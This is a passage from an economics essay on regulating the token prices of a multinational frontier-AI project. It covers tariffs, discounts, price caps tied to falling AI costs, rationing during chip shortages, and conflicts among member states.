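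Letting firms choose between the two-part tariff and a plain price of $4 would protect light users. Seats that used fewer than 6 million tokens would be cheaper on the plain price, and heavier ones on the two-part tariff. Light users would contribute less than $18 each to fixed costs and heavy ones exactly $18, so the project would have to set both tariffs slightly higher to break even. The project could also charge for reserved capacity, such as a maximum number of tokens per minute, because reservations track its need for machines more closely than total token use does.

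Volume discounts can have the same effect as a margin squeeze. Suppose one large firm buys 40% of the tokens and negotiates a price of $3. To cover its costs, the project must charge everyone else $4.67, since 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4.67 = 4. The large firm would earn $10 a seat, while its competitors would earn nothing.

Developers already give some customers contractual discounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that these discounts and price cuts on new models together reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The project could justify a discount where a customer saves it money, for instance by committing to steady use or accepting delayed answers. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, in which customers send many requests together and wait for the results. Small firms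 can get that discount as easily as large ones. They would find it harder to commit to a year's purchases, but they could do so jointly through a reseller.

### Today's prices, serving costs and training budgets

Developers usually charge different prices for new input, cached input and output. Cached input is text that the model has processed recently, such as the instructions an agent sends again at every step. The table combines the three prices into one, assuming that 5% of tokens are output and 90% of the input is cached. The 90% figure is the top of the 87–90% range that Tunguz (2026) uses in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* to model a company that runs AI models. The combined prices leave out the extra charge for storing text in the cache.

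| Model | New input, per million | Cached input | Output | Combined price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $2.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $4.31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.04 |

The prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and from OpenAI's price list before it released GPT-6.2. Judging by them, $4 per million tokens seems realistic for a frontier model, at least for work that repeats a lot of its input. With no caching, Fable 5.2 would cost $9.60 per million tokens, and the firm would spend $57.60 on a seat it sells for $40.

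The assumed serving cost may be a little high. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Rijo gives its revenue for the period as $16.3 billion. Serving therefore took less than about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with 25 cents in the example. Some of that revenue came from subscriptions, so this is only a rough comparison with API sales.

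The $30 billion of fixed costs is plausible for one developer this year but probably too low for next year. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. If serving still took less than a third of that, more than $26 billion a year was left for research, training and other work. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

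If the project's fixed costs also quadrupled in a year, to $120 billion, it would have to sell four times as many tokens to keep its price at $4. That much growth might be possible, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the industry's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The project would avoid the duplicate research that competing developers pay for now, though its members might spend the savings on larger training runs instead of lowering prices.

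### Should the price fall thirteenfold a year?

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. It compares the cheapest ways of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In one case, the cost per question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

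At that rate, work that costs $4 today would cost 31 cents in a year. A firm content with today's quality would then pay under $2 a seat instead of $24, and its profit would rise from $4 to about $26 unless competition forced it to cut its own price. But a firm that always needed the newest model might save little. Much of the fall in price comes from smaller models catching up with older, larger ones, while the newest models still sell for tens of dollars per million output tokens.

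The project could therefore charge different prices for different models, and the regulator would need to review the older ones first. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. A $4 price set at release could be nearly three times too high after three months. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. A monopoly could charge that premium for much longer.

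Other measurements show much smaller falls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices for the same models fell by about 10% a year, or about 50% a year after adjusting for quality. The cost of completing a task stopped falling because newer models used more tokens to reason. The same problem arises in the example when each seat doubles its use. Studies also differ on how fast the cost per correct answer is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

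These differences would make it hard to set a price cap, the maximum a regulator allows a company to charge for a fixed period. A common formula is

next year's cap = this year's cap × (1 + inflation − *X*)

where *X* is the improvement in efficiency that the regulator expects. The company keeps any further savings until the next review. If the project halved its serving cost during the year, it would earn an extra $5 billion, which gives it a reason to become more efficient. Recalculating the price from actual costs every month would remove that reason.

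Ignoring inflation, a $4 cap would fall after a year to 31 cents using Epoch AI's estimate, $1.93 using Zhu's quality-adjusted estimate, and $3.62 using the posted prices. Zhu found that leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimated annual fall by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. A regulator should be very reluctant to write a single figure for *X* into a treaty.

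It would be safer for the regulator to set the price of each new model from audited costs and then apply a falling cap to that model. The project might respond by retiring cheap old models early, so the regulator would also need to require it to supply each model for a minimum period. The project might also replace a model with one that uses twice as many tokens for the same task, which would double the price of the task without breaking a per-token cap. The regulator could check for this by running a fixed set of ordinary tasks on both models and comparing the bills.

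### When there are not enough chips

In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, despite record spending. In November, Epoch AI said demand for chips still exceeded supply. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long-term contracts. This was one of the main reasons for its $567 million operating loss that quarter.

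Machines would probably account for most of the $1 serving cost in the example. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the building cost is spread over five years, running costs are about 11% of the total. An extra million tokens on an idle machine might therefore cost the project 11 cents. If the machine is full, the project has to turn away one customer to serve another.

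Suppose customers want 20% more tokens at $4 per million than the project's machines can serve. The project could rent more machines, but they might be expensive. Tunguz reports that the data-centre company CoreWeave sells some capacity for more than $40 million per megawatt a year, over four times the average for its existing business. If the extra tokens cost $4.40 per million to serve, the project's average cost would rise only to $4.07, because the extra sales would help pay for training. The firm's profit would fall from $4 to about $3.60 a seat, but it would still be much better off than if it could not get enough tokens. The project should therefore rent expensive machines before it rations tokens.

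If no machines were available, the project could raise its price until demand matched supply. A price of $5 would put this firm out of business and give the project another $10 billion a year. A monopoly that profits from shortages has little reason to build enough capacity. If the project instead cut every order by the same proportion, the firm would get 5 million tokens for each seat that needed 6 million, and everyone would have a reason to order more than they needed. Allocating tokens by past use would protect established firms, as Comsat's reservations on Intelsat's satellites did.

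Charging for speed is a better way to manage short peaks. OpenAI charges double for its fast service and half price for slower ones, and Anthropic also charges double for a mode that is up to 2.5 times faster. Customers can then decide which work is urgent. For a longer shortage, the project could allocate most tokens by recent use at the regulated price, reserve some for new firms, and auction the rest. It should return the auction profits to its customers in proportion to their use, so that it doesn't profit from the shortage. The treaty would also have to specify how much capacity governments could take, since a regulated price doesn't help firms if there is no capacity left for them to buy.

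### Who gains from a low price?

If the project charged only its marginal cost of $1, downstream firms would save $18 a seat and the project's members would have to pay $30 billion a year. How much of the saving reached users would depend on competition among the firms. If competition was strong, a firm charging $40 might have to cut its price to $22 and would still earn $4 a seat, though it would probably sell more seats. If its customers found it hard to leave, it could keep its price at $40 and earn $22 a seat. Similarly, the carriers that bought satellite capacity from Comsat could keep the savings when the regulator cut Comsat's charges.

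A very low price may therefore help downstream firms less than one that is the same for everyone and does not change suddenly.

Member states would have conflicting interests over the price. If a higher price did not reduce use, a country would gain from it whenever its share of the project's profit exceeded its share of use. Suppose the United States received 52% of the profit, in line with its stake in Forethought's draft, and accounted for 30% of use. Raising the price from $4 to $4.67 would bring it about $3.5 billion more a year and cost its firms and users an extra $2 billion. A smaller founder with 2% of the profit and 5% of use would receive an extra $0.13 billion and pay an extra $0.33 billion.

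Intelsat largely avoided this conflict by tying ownership to use. Forethought's draft does not tie them, so smaller members with many application businesses would have good reason to insist on a cost-based price in the treaty. They might have to accept a higher price than they wanted in return for American money, especially since a price below average cost would make members subsidise users in countries that had paid nothing towards the project.
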